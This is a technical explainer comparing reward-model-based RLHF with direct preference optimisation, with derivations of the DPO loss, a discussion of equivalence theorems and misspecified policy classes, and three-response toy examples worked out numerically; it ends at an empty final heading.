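# Learning a reward model first or fitting the policy directly: what each approach to preference data can represent and learn

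## Two ways to train a language model on preferences

Preference training comes late in a language model's training. The model has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and it has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates good answers written by people. Preference training adds people's judgments about which of two answers to the same question is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

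Developers use these comparisons in two main ways. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate network, the reward model, to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way. The newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the language model to the comparisons in a single supervised step, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). In theory, both methods have the same goal. Whether they produce the same model depends on what the networks can represent, how many comparisons there are, and which answers people compared.

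### Prompts, responses and preferences

A prompt $x$ is the text a user sends, and a response $y$ is the whole text the model returns. A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each response to each prompt. A language model is a policy. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the winner. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the longer answer. The label doesn't show whether the user preferred it for the name or the caveat, or how strong the preference was.

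To get from labels to scores, both methods usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these chances, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

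Both methods also need a fixed starting point. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy has moved from it:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

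The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows when $\pi$ gives high probability to responses that are rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL penalty is $\beta$ times the divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and a policy without a penalty may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

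### The two-stage pipeline

Stage one fits the reward model to $n$ preference pairs, where $y^w$ is the winner of a pair and $y^l$ the loser:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal F} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^w) - r(x_i, y_i^l)\big)$$

Fitting the reward model is ordinary classification. It searches $\mathcal F$, the set of reward functions the chosen network can express, for the one that makes the recorded choices most probable.

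Stage two freezes $\hat r$ and looks for a policy that scores well without straying:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{RLHF}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, \hat r(x,y) \; - \; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the language model can express. The average is over responses sampled from the current policy, so training has to alternate between generating responses and scoring them. Because text is discrete, no gradient passes through the sampling step, so developers use reinforcement learning. The classic choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Alongside the policy, PPO usually trains a value network that predicts future reward, which makes the updates less noisy. A newer algorithm, GRPO, has no value network and instead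 compares each response's score with the average score of a group sampled for the same prompt.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO minimises one loss over the same fixed pairs:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^w \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^w \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^l \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^l \mid x_i)}\right)$$

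This is the stage-one formula with the reward network's score replaced by $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the implicit reward. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more likely than it was at the start. The substitution comes from solving stage two analytically, assuming the policy can take any form.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 2% each, and training moves the winner to 4% and the loser to 1%. With $\beta = 1$, the gap in implicit reward is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, and the predicted chance of winning is 80%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same movement yields a gap of 0.14 and a chance of only 53%. At that setting, a reward gap of 1 requires the ratio between the two probabilities to shift by a factor of $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000. Small changes at each of several hundred tokens can multiply to a shift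 this large. The loss has no separate KL term, and $\beta$ affects the loss only through this scaling.

Training widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser. The loss depends only on that gap, so both probabilities can fall as long as the loser's falls by a larger factor. Each step is larger for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

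DPO in this form is offline, meaning that the responses exist before training starts, and often another model wrote them. Online DPO uses the same loss but samples new responses during training. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which each step draws a prompt, samples two responses from the current policy, asks another language model which is better, and updates the policy on that pair. A reward model can also label the responses. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) use one to score a set of new responses to each everyday user request, then pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They also treat "online" as a matter of degree. A copy of the policy generates the responses, and they replace that copy with the current policy every $s$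 updates. Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and offline when the copy is never replaced. Their semi-online runs use values of $s$ between 5 and 100.

| Training run | What it trains | What it samples | What it keeps in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage: reward model | Reward model | Nothing; the pairs are fixed | Reward model |
| Two-stage: policy, with PPO | Policy and value network | Responses from the current policy | Policy, value network, reward model, reference policy |
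| DPO | Policy | Nothing; the pairs are fixed | Policy, plus the reference policy or its saved log-probabilities |
| Online DPO | Policy | Responses from the current policy | Policy, reference policy, and a reward model or judge |

With a fixed dataset, a developer can run the reference policy over the data once, store the log-probabilities and unload the network. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this halves peak memory. Online DPO generates its responses during training, so a developer cannot compute their log-probabilities in advance.

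### How to score the result

A comparison of the two methods needs a measure of success that favours neither. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, use the regularised value, which is the stage-two objective with the true reward $r^*$ in place of the learned one:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r^*(x,y) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

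Nobody can compute this for a real model, because the true reward $r^*$ is unknown. It is used in theory and in experiments where the researcher chooses $r^*$. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, instead judge policies by expected true reward alone, the unregularised value. Both methods then have an extra error term, because neither is trained to maximise that value. Shi and colleagues prefer the regularised value for this reason, and it is the fairer test of the methods as designed. A user who sees only the answers might reasonably care more about the unregularised value.

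### Reward classes and policy classes

The sets $\mathcal F$ and $\Pi$ in the formulas above are the reward class and the policy class. A target is realisable if the class contains it. If not, the class is misspecified, and training cannot reach the target exactly with any amount of data.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) uses a policy class small enough to work out by hand. There is one prompt with three possible responses, and the policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$. The probabilities of the responses are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$, which makes all three equally likely. Raising $\theta$ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely. No value of $\theta$ makes both responses 1 and 2 more likely than response 3.

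Now let the true rewards be 2, 3 and 1, and set $\beta = 1$. Among all policies, the one with the highest regularised value gives the responses probabilities of about 24%, 67% and 9%. The class does not contain this policy, because it makes responses 1 and 2 both likelier than response 3. The best policy in the class has $\theta$ near $-1$ and gives probabilities of 9%, 66% and 25%. Its probability for response 2 is about right, but those for responses 1 and 3 are nearly swapped. The regularised value is 2.00 for the uniform reference, 2.15 for the best policy in the class and 2.31 for the best policy overall. Without regularisation, restricting the policy to this class does not limit the expected reward, because pushing $\theta$ far below zero makes response 2 almost certain and brings the expected reward arbitrarily close to 3, the most any policy could earn.

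Every policy class has an implicit reward class, the set of implicit rewards of its policies. In the toy case, these rewards have the form $(\theta, -\theta, 0)$, up to a constant added to all three. The true rewards, after subtracting 1 from each, are $(1, 2, 0)$, which no $\theta$ produces. A reward model that gives the scores $(w, 2w, 0)$, where $w$ is adjustable, produces them at $w = 1$. Both classes have one parameter, but only the reward model's class can represent the true rewards, so the number of parameters does not determine which rewards a class can represent.

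The same thing can happen with real networks, even when the reward model and the policy start from the same checkpoint. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's final layer, which gives probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two reward calculations. The explicit reward model runs the whole prompt and response through the network and applies a linear function to the internal vector at the end of the sequence. The implicit reward uses the vector just before each token of the response to calculate that token's probability, then adds up the logarithms. Because the two calculations use different vectors and different final layers, a setting of the weights that gives the right scores in one may have no counterpart in the other.

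Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call explicit reward models "global" and those built from a policy's log-probabilities "local". Each policy defines its own local reward model. The two classes are isomorphic if the global models cover the same set of functions as the local ones, which is a further assumption. In practice, developers do not always come close to meeting this assumption. Shi and colleagues point to InstructGPT, which paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

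### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about RLHF and DPO often slide between three questions.

The policies that the class can express depend on the architecture and, for implicit rewards, on the reference policy, but not on the data. In the toy case, they are the one-parameter family obtained by varying $\theta$.

Even with unlimited data, the policy a method selects from a class depends on its training objective. Two objectives can select different policies from the same class, and the selected policy may not have the highest regularised value in that class. The objectives may agree if the class contains the ideal policy, but if it doesn't, they make different trade-offs among the available policies.

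A method trained on a few thousand noisy labels can learn a policy far from the right one, even if the right policy is in its class and it is certain to reach it with enough data. Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 1, so the better one wins 73% of comparisons, and ten people compare them. If the better response wins seven times, the best-fitting gap is 0.85. If it wins nine times, which happens in about one case out of six, the best-fitting gap is 2.2.

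The last two are easy to confuse because papers use the same terms differently. Shi and colleagues use "exact optimization" to mean unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Nika and colleagues use it to mean a perfect optimiser working on a finite dataset, so their "exact" error bounds still shrink as the number of comparisons grows. The source of the labels in online DPO also varies between papers. In the theory of Shi and colleagues, the labels on fresh pairs follow the true human preference probabilities. In the training runs of Guo and colleagues, they come from another language model, which can be wrong. Lanchantin and colleagues use a reward model for everyday requests, which can also be wrong, and a program for maths problems that checks each final answer against a reference answer.

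## When the two approaches give the same policy

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to produce the same policy as the two-stage pipeline. They solved the pipeline's second stage analytically, rewrote the reward in terms of the resulting policy, and substituted that expression into the Bradley-Terry model.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Stage two looks for the policy with the highest expected reward after the KL penalty. Take one prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$, and define a policy from them:

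$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so responses with high rewards gain at the expense of the others. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we solve this formula for $r$ and substitute the answer into the stage-two objective, the objective becomes

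$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \;=\; \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r\big)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every policy. The KL divergence on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi_r$ are equal. So $\pi_r$ is the best policy, and its regularised value is $\beta \log Z(x)$.

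Rafailov and colleagues took this solution from earlier work on reinforcement learning. The solution is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

DPO gets around the sum by running the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

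Every reward function is therefore the implicit reward of its own optimal policy, plus a constant for each prompt. This holds for the true reward $r^*$ and its optimal policy $\pi^*$ too. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both, so it cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

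The only unknown left is $\pi^*$. If we replace it with a trainable policy and maximize the probability of the recorded choices, we get the DPO loss with its terms in a different order. The cancellation also works for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings of several responses. In both models, all the responses must answer the same prompt, since $Z(x)$ differs between prompts.

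*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO's KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. More precisely, any policy is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised problem for its own implicit reward. DPO therefore always returns a policy that balances reward against divergence correctly for some reward function, but that function may not be close to the true reward.

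### What the derivation assumes about the policy class

The closed-form solution is the best of all possible policies. Rafailov and colleagues prove this in an appendix, assuming "a general non-parametric policy class", one that contains every assignment of probabilities to responses.

A real language model has a fixed architecture and may be unable to express $\pi_r$. In that case, stage two selects the policy in $\Pi$ with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$, as the rewritten objective shows. DPO selects the policy in $\Pi$ whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons, which can be a different policy.

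The implicit reward class makes it possible to say what DPO can fit. In symbols, it is

$$\mathcal F_\Pi = \left\{ \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \; : \; \pi \in \Pi \right\}$$

If $\Pi$ contains every policy, and the reference policy gives every response positive probability, then $\mathcal F_\Pi$ contains every reward function up to a constant for each prompt. This is because subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any $r$ leaves the implicit reward of $\pi_r$.

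An implicit reward must satisfy $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = 1$, because the terms of that sum are the policy's probabilities. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward for a prompt multiplies the sum by $e^{c/\beta}$, so only one choice of constant satisfies the equation. Policies therefore correspond one to one with reward functions, if we treat reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt as the same. Those constants affect neither the comparisons nor the optimal policy. So with an unrestricted policy class, DPO can fit any preferences that a reward model could fit under Bradley-Terry.

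### Three responses, worked both ways

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy makes them equally likely, $\beta = 1$, and the number of comparisons is unlimited. A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time.

In the two-stage pipeline, the reward model can fit these percentages exactly. Its scores might be 2, 1 and 0, or 7, 6 and 5, since only the gaps between scores matter. Stage two weights the responses by $e^2$, $e$ and 1, which are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

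DPO matches the same percentages without computing scores first. The reference probabilities are equal and cancel, so the loss is lowest when $\log(\pi(A)/\pi(B)) = 1$ and $\log(\pi(B)/\pi(C)) = 1$. This means A must be $e$ times as likely as B, and B $e$ times as likely as C. The only probabilities that satisfy this and add up to 1 are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

| Response | True reward | Reference probability | Probability by either route | Implicit reward |
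|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 | −1.31 |

Each implicit reward is 1.31 below the true reward. This difference is the prompt constant $\beta \log Z$, which is also the regularised value of the optimal policy, compared with 1 for the uniform reference.

The two routes have to use the same $\beta$ to give the same policy. With $\beta = 0.5$, both give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A developer can try several values of $\beta$ in stage two without refitting the reward model, while DPO needs a new training run for each value.

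### One projection or two

Swamy and colleagues describe both methods as projections. Projecting onto a set means picking the member closest to a given starting point, as measured here by KL divergence. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters.

Fitting a model by maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{data} \,\|\, \text{model})$, which is large when the model gives a low probability to something common in the data. DPO makes one such projection, from the comparisons directly onto the policy class.

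The two-stage pipeline first projects the comparisons onto the reward class, also under forward KL. The fitted reward $\hat r$ has an optimal policy $\pi_{\hat r}$, which the second stage projects onto the policy class by minimising the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\hat r})$. The reverse KL is large when $\pi$ often produces responses that $\pi_{\hat r}$ would rarely produce.

It is not obvious what learning a reward model first could add. Swamy and colleagues point to the data processing inequality, the information-theory result that processing data can lose information but cannot create it. A reward model therefore cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on. Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorems give conditions under which learning the reward model first also loses nothing.

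The simpler theorem leaves out the reference policy. It sets $\beta = 1$ and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which favours policies that spread their probability widely. It assumes that the reward class contains exactly the functions $\log \pi$ for $\pi$ in $\Pi$, and that both methods optimise perfectly. Under these assumptions, both methods return the same policy. Stage one and the direct method maximise the same likelihood over the same set of functions, so both find the same function, $\log \hat\pi$. With this function as the reward, the policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy is $\hat\pi$ itself. Since $\hat\pi$ is already in the policy class, the second projection leaves it unchanged.

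This argument does not require the true reward to be in either class, or the dataset to be large or representative. If the labels are misleading, both methods produce the same flawed policy.

Adding a reference policy requires another condition. The theorem still defines the reward class as the functions $\log \pi$, without the reference. Out of all policies, let $\pi_{\text{mle}}$ be the one that best fits the comparisons without a reference, and $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ the one that best fits them with it. The probabilities under $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ are proportional to the product of those under $\pi_{\text{mle}}$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A network that can express both factors may not be able to express their product, so Swamy and colleagues assume that $\Pi$ contains both $\pi_{\text{mle}}$ and $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$, which they call realisability. This assumption concerns the best fits to a given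 dataset, which may be far from the true optimum $\pi^*$.

The proofs also assume that each optimisation problem has a single solution. Without that assumption, the theorems guarantee only that the two methods have the same set of solutions. In the three-response example, suppose people compare only A and B. Their choices fix the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, but C can have any probability. A reward model can likewise give C any score. Each score for C corresponds to one policy, so the two sets of solutions match, but a reward model and a DPO run trained on the same pairs may reach different solutions. For a language model, almost every possible response is, like C, missing from the comparisons. The theorems do not cover how the network and the optimiser determine the probabilities of these responses.

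Stage two is particularly hard to optimise perfectly. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is constant for a given prompt, so it does not change which policy is best. But Rafailov and colleagues note that without a correction for this term, gradient estimates become very noisy, which can make reinforcement learning unstable. A value network can estimate the term, but it may also be hard to train. DPO does not need this estimate.

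Published comparisons mostly favour two-stage online training over offline methods, and Swamy and colleagues use the theorems to narrow down which assumption fails in practice. They do not conclude that developers can use the methods interchangeably.

### Equality with unlimited data

Shi and colleagues compare the regularised values that the two methods reach with unlimited comparisons. They sample the pairs from the reference policy, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

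Their Proposition 1 assumes that the reward class contains $r^*$ and the policy class contains $\pi^*$. Reward learning then recovers the true reward up to a constant, and optimizing the policy against that reward finds $\pi^*$. DPO also finds $\pi^*$, because no other policy in the class fits the preference probabilities better.

The reward model and the policy do not have to be equally flexible for the two approaches to agree. In the three-response example, suppose the reward model can only give scores of the form $(2w, w, 0)$, which have one adjustable number, while the policy can be any distribution over the three responses, which takes two. With enough comparisons, both approaches still lead to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. After only a few dozen noisy comparisons, they would usually give different answers, because the reward model has less to estimate.

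Training can also take different paths to the shared optimum. Shi and colleagues analyse online DPO with a sampling scheme that draws some pairs from the current policy. In the remaining pairs, one response comes from a version of the policy moved further from the reference, and the other from a version moved back towards it. They show that each gradient step is then approximately a gradient ascent step on the regularised value. The approximation gets worse as the range of the rewards grows and as the implicit reward gets further from the true reward.

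One experiment used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), with an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward. The two-stage runs used this reward directly, as if stage one had learned it perfectly. With rewards multiplied by 0.4, 1 and 4, the two-stage runs clearly outperformed online DPO at the larger scales. This doesn't refute Proposition 1, which describes the optimum, not where a finite training run stops. It is also unclear whether GPT-2 Large can express the optimal policy for this reward, even with every layer trainable.

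More surprisingly, Proposition 6 shows that the two methods also reach the same regularised value when neither class contains the truth but the classes are isomorphic, meaning that $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal F_\Pi$ contain the same functions up to prompt constants. Both methods fit the same likelihood over the same functions, so the reward model and DPO's implicit reward are the same. DPO's policy is already optimal for that reward, and it is in the class that stage two searches. Because the definition of $\mathcal F_\Pi$ includes the reference policy, this version does not need the realisability condition of Swamy and colleagues.

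In Gopalan and colleagues' example of a one-parameter policy class, the true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. If the reward model has the same form as the implicit rewards, $(\theta, -\theta, 0)$, and people compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit is $\theta \approx -0.43$ for both methods, and both produce probabilities of about 21%, 48% and 31%. Their shared policy has a regularised value of 2.11, while the best policy in the class reaches 2.15. Agreement between the methods therefore doesn't show that either has found the best available policy.

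A developer could guarantee that the reward and policy classes are isomorphic by using $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward model in stage one. But fitting that reward model is DPO, which already produces the policy, so stage two would be redundant.

### Does the reference policy have to rank pairs correctly?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that all this depends on a hidden condition. In their account, the two methods have equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the data, with preferred response $y^w$ and rejected response $y^l$, satisfies

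$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l \mid x)} > -\,\frac{r^*(x,y^w) - r^*(x,y^l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference policy favours the rejected response by too much, the KL penalty outweighs the reward gap, and even the optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives the rejected response at least as much probability as the preferred one.

Suppose two responses have a reward gap of 1, and $\beta = 1$. The reference policy gives the better response 9% and the worse one 91%, a ratio of one to ten, so the condition fails. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response by $e$, which raises its probability to 21%. Yang and colleagues say that the two-stage pipeline stops there, while DPO keeps increasing the odds of the better response without limit.

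With Bradley-Terry labels, DPO also stops at 21%. The better response wins 73% of comparisons, and the other 27% push the policy toward the worse response. At the 21% policy, the implicit reward gap is 1 and the average loss is 0.58. Increasing the gap to 2 raises the loss to 0.66. So DPO and the two-stage pipeline have the same optimum here, even though the condition fails.

Yang and colleagues' argument depends on counting the pair in one order only, with the better response always the winner. The loss then drops from 0.31 to 0.13 as the gap goes from 1 to 2, and keeps dropping as the gap grows. But this calculation never uses the fact that the condition fails. It gives the same result for a pair that the reference policy ranks correctly, so it would imply that the methods differ there too, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. The proof of that half relies on Bradley-Terry probabilities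 and would also work without the condition.

One-sided labels cause trouble for both methods. A reward model fitted to them also has no finite best gap between the two responses' rewards, and a policy optimised against that model would have the same problem. Yang and colleagues compare DPO on one-sided labels with a pipeline that already has the true reward, so the difference they find comes from the labels. They state in their main text that DPO's central substitution is valid only if the optimal policy prefers the preferred response, but in their appendix they correctly state that it holds either way.

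The theorem therefore does not contradict the equivalence results for Bradley-Terry data. Yang and colleagues apply a different standard of success, which is whether the trained policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The KL-penalised objective doesn't guarantee this, and they acknowledge that the two-stage optimum fails in the same cases. They call a policy undesirable if it has improved on the reference but still favours the rejected response. The 21% policy is undesirable by that definition, although it maximises the shared objective. Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), may well be a good idea, but it changes the objective by adding a margin that pushes the preferred response further ahead.

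They also measured how often the condition fails. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and $\beta = 0.1$, it failed for 45.5% of pairs. The log-probability gaps between responses had a standard deviation of about 47, while the reward gap divided by $\beta$ averaged only 0.20. Some of that spread is expected, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and depends heavily on length. The average of 0.20 implies a reward gap of 0.02, at which the preferred response would win only 50.5% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. It seems more likely that the reward scores were on a smaller scale than the model assumes. A gap of 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale would be 10 after dividing by $\beta$, and fewer pairs would fail.

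In another experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17%, 15% and 16%, while CPO's were 28%, 27% and 24%. A bad reference policy is a practical problem for DPO. But none of these runs used a two-stage pipeline with the same damaged reference, so they do not show whether it would have done any better.

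## When the policy class is too small

Suppose a reward model can learn the true reward, but no setting of the language model's weights gives the optimal policy $\pi^*$. The two-stage pipeline and DPO then generally return different policies, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. Gopalan and colleagues work out which policy DPO returns. It depends on how often people compared each pair of responses, though these frequencies would not affect the optimum if the policy class contained $\pi^*$.

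### A projection weighted by comparison counts

Take one pair of responses. Let $p$ be the true chance that the first beats the second, and $q$ the chance implied by the policy's implicit reward. Averaged over many labels, the DPO loss on this pair is

$$-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) \;=\; H(p) + d(p \,\|\, q), \qquad d(p \,\|\, q) = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Here $d$ is the KL divergence between two biased coins, and the entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the labels are. No policy can change $H(p)$, so training can only reduce $d$. If people compare the pair $y, y'$ a total of $n_{x,y,y'}$ times, summing over pairs gives Gopalan and colleagues' Proposition 1:

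$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal F_\Pi} \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d\Big(\sigma\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big) \,\Big\|\, \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\Big)$$

DPO projects the true reward onto the implicit reward class, weighting each pair of responses by how many times it was compared. The weights don't matter if the class contains the true reward, because DPO can then fit every pair exactly. Otherwise, fitting one pair better means fitting another worse, and the weights determine which pairs DPO fits worse.

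The same thing happens when someone fits a straight line to a curve. The best line depends on where along the curve the data points lie, and collecting more points in the same places doesn't change that.

### Three responses and one adjustable number

Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter policy class has probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and is small enough to work through completely. The reference policy is again uniform, and the true rewards, after subtracting 1 from each, are 1, 2 and 0. For any $\beta$, the implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0. Each pair on its own determines a value of $\theta$.

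| Pair | True reward gap | Implicit reward gap | $\theta$ that matches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus 2 | −1 | $2\beta\theta$ | $-1/(2\beta)$ |
| 1 minus 3 | 1 | $\beta\theta$ | $+1/\beta$ |
| 2 minus 3 | 2 | $-\beta\theta$ | $-2/\beta$ |

The three values disagree, and one has the opposite sign. If people compare one pair far more often than the others, DPO returns a $\theta$ close to that pair's value. With equal counts, it returns about $-0.43/\beta$. The two-stage pipeline, given the true reward, returns about $-1/(2\beta)$ when $\beta$ is large. The table below gives directly calculated results at $\beta = 5$.

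| Policy | $\theta$ | Probabilities of 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward | Regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly pair 1–3 | 0.20 | 40%, 27%, 33% | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| DPO, mostly pair 1–2 | −0.10 | 30%, 37%, 33% | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| DPO, mostly pair 2–3 | −0.40 | 21%, 47%, 32% | 1.16 | 0.90 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.09 | 31%, 36%, 33% | 1.03 | 1.02 |
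| Two-stage, large-$\beta$ formula | −0.10 | 30%, 37%, 33% | 1.03 | 1.02 |

The formula is slightly off at this $\beta$. The exact two-stage optimum is $\theta = -0.11$, with an expected reward of 1.04.

When pair 1–3 dominates, DPO makes response 2, the best response, less likely than it was before training, and the expected reward falls. People's labels are correct on average, and response 1 is better than response 3, but this policy can only make response 1 more likely by making response 2 less likely.

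If the two-stage pipeline has the true reward, it can't end up with lower expected reward than the reference. The reference is in the policy class and its KL penalty is zero, so the best policy in the class has at least the same regularised value. Since the penalty is never negative, that policy's expected reward is also at least as high as the reference's.

For pair 2–3, DPO reaches an expected reward of 1.16, well above that of the two-stage policy. But it moves four times as far from the reference as the large-$\beta$ formula specifies, and the KL penalty brings its regularised value down to 0.90, below that of the reference. A two-stage run with $\beta \approx 1.75$ would produce the same policy, so DPO has in effect used a smaller $\beta$ than the developer chose. The result for pair 1–3 can't be explained this way, because no positive $\beta$ would lead the two-stage pipeline to $\theta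 = 0.2$.

A moderate imbalance is enough to cause the reversal. If people compare pairs 1–2 and 2–3 equally often, DPO moves in the wrong direction once they compare pair 1–3 more than about 3.65 times as often as each of the others. At the threshold, it returns the reference policy unchanged. The threshold is the same for every $\beta$ because the loss depends on $\theta$ only through $\beta\theta$.

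Gopalan and colleagues simulated 50 comparisons of pair 1–3 and five of each of the other pairs. DPO reached $\theta = 0.40$, which corresponds to $\beta = 1$, and the expected reward fell from 1.00 to 0.895. They also tried two variants of DPO: IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, and DPOP, which adds a term that favours raising the preferred response's probability. Both also moved $\theta$ in the wrong direction, but only to 0.10.

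### Full coverage is not enough

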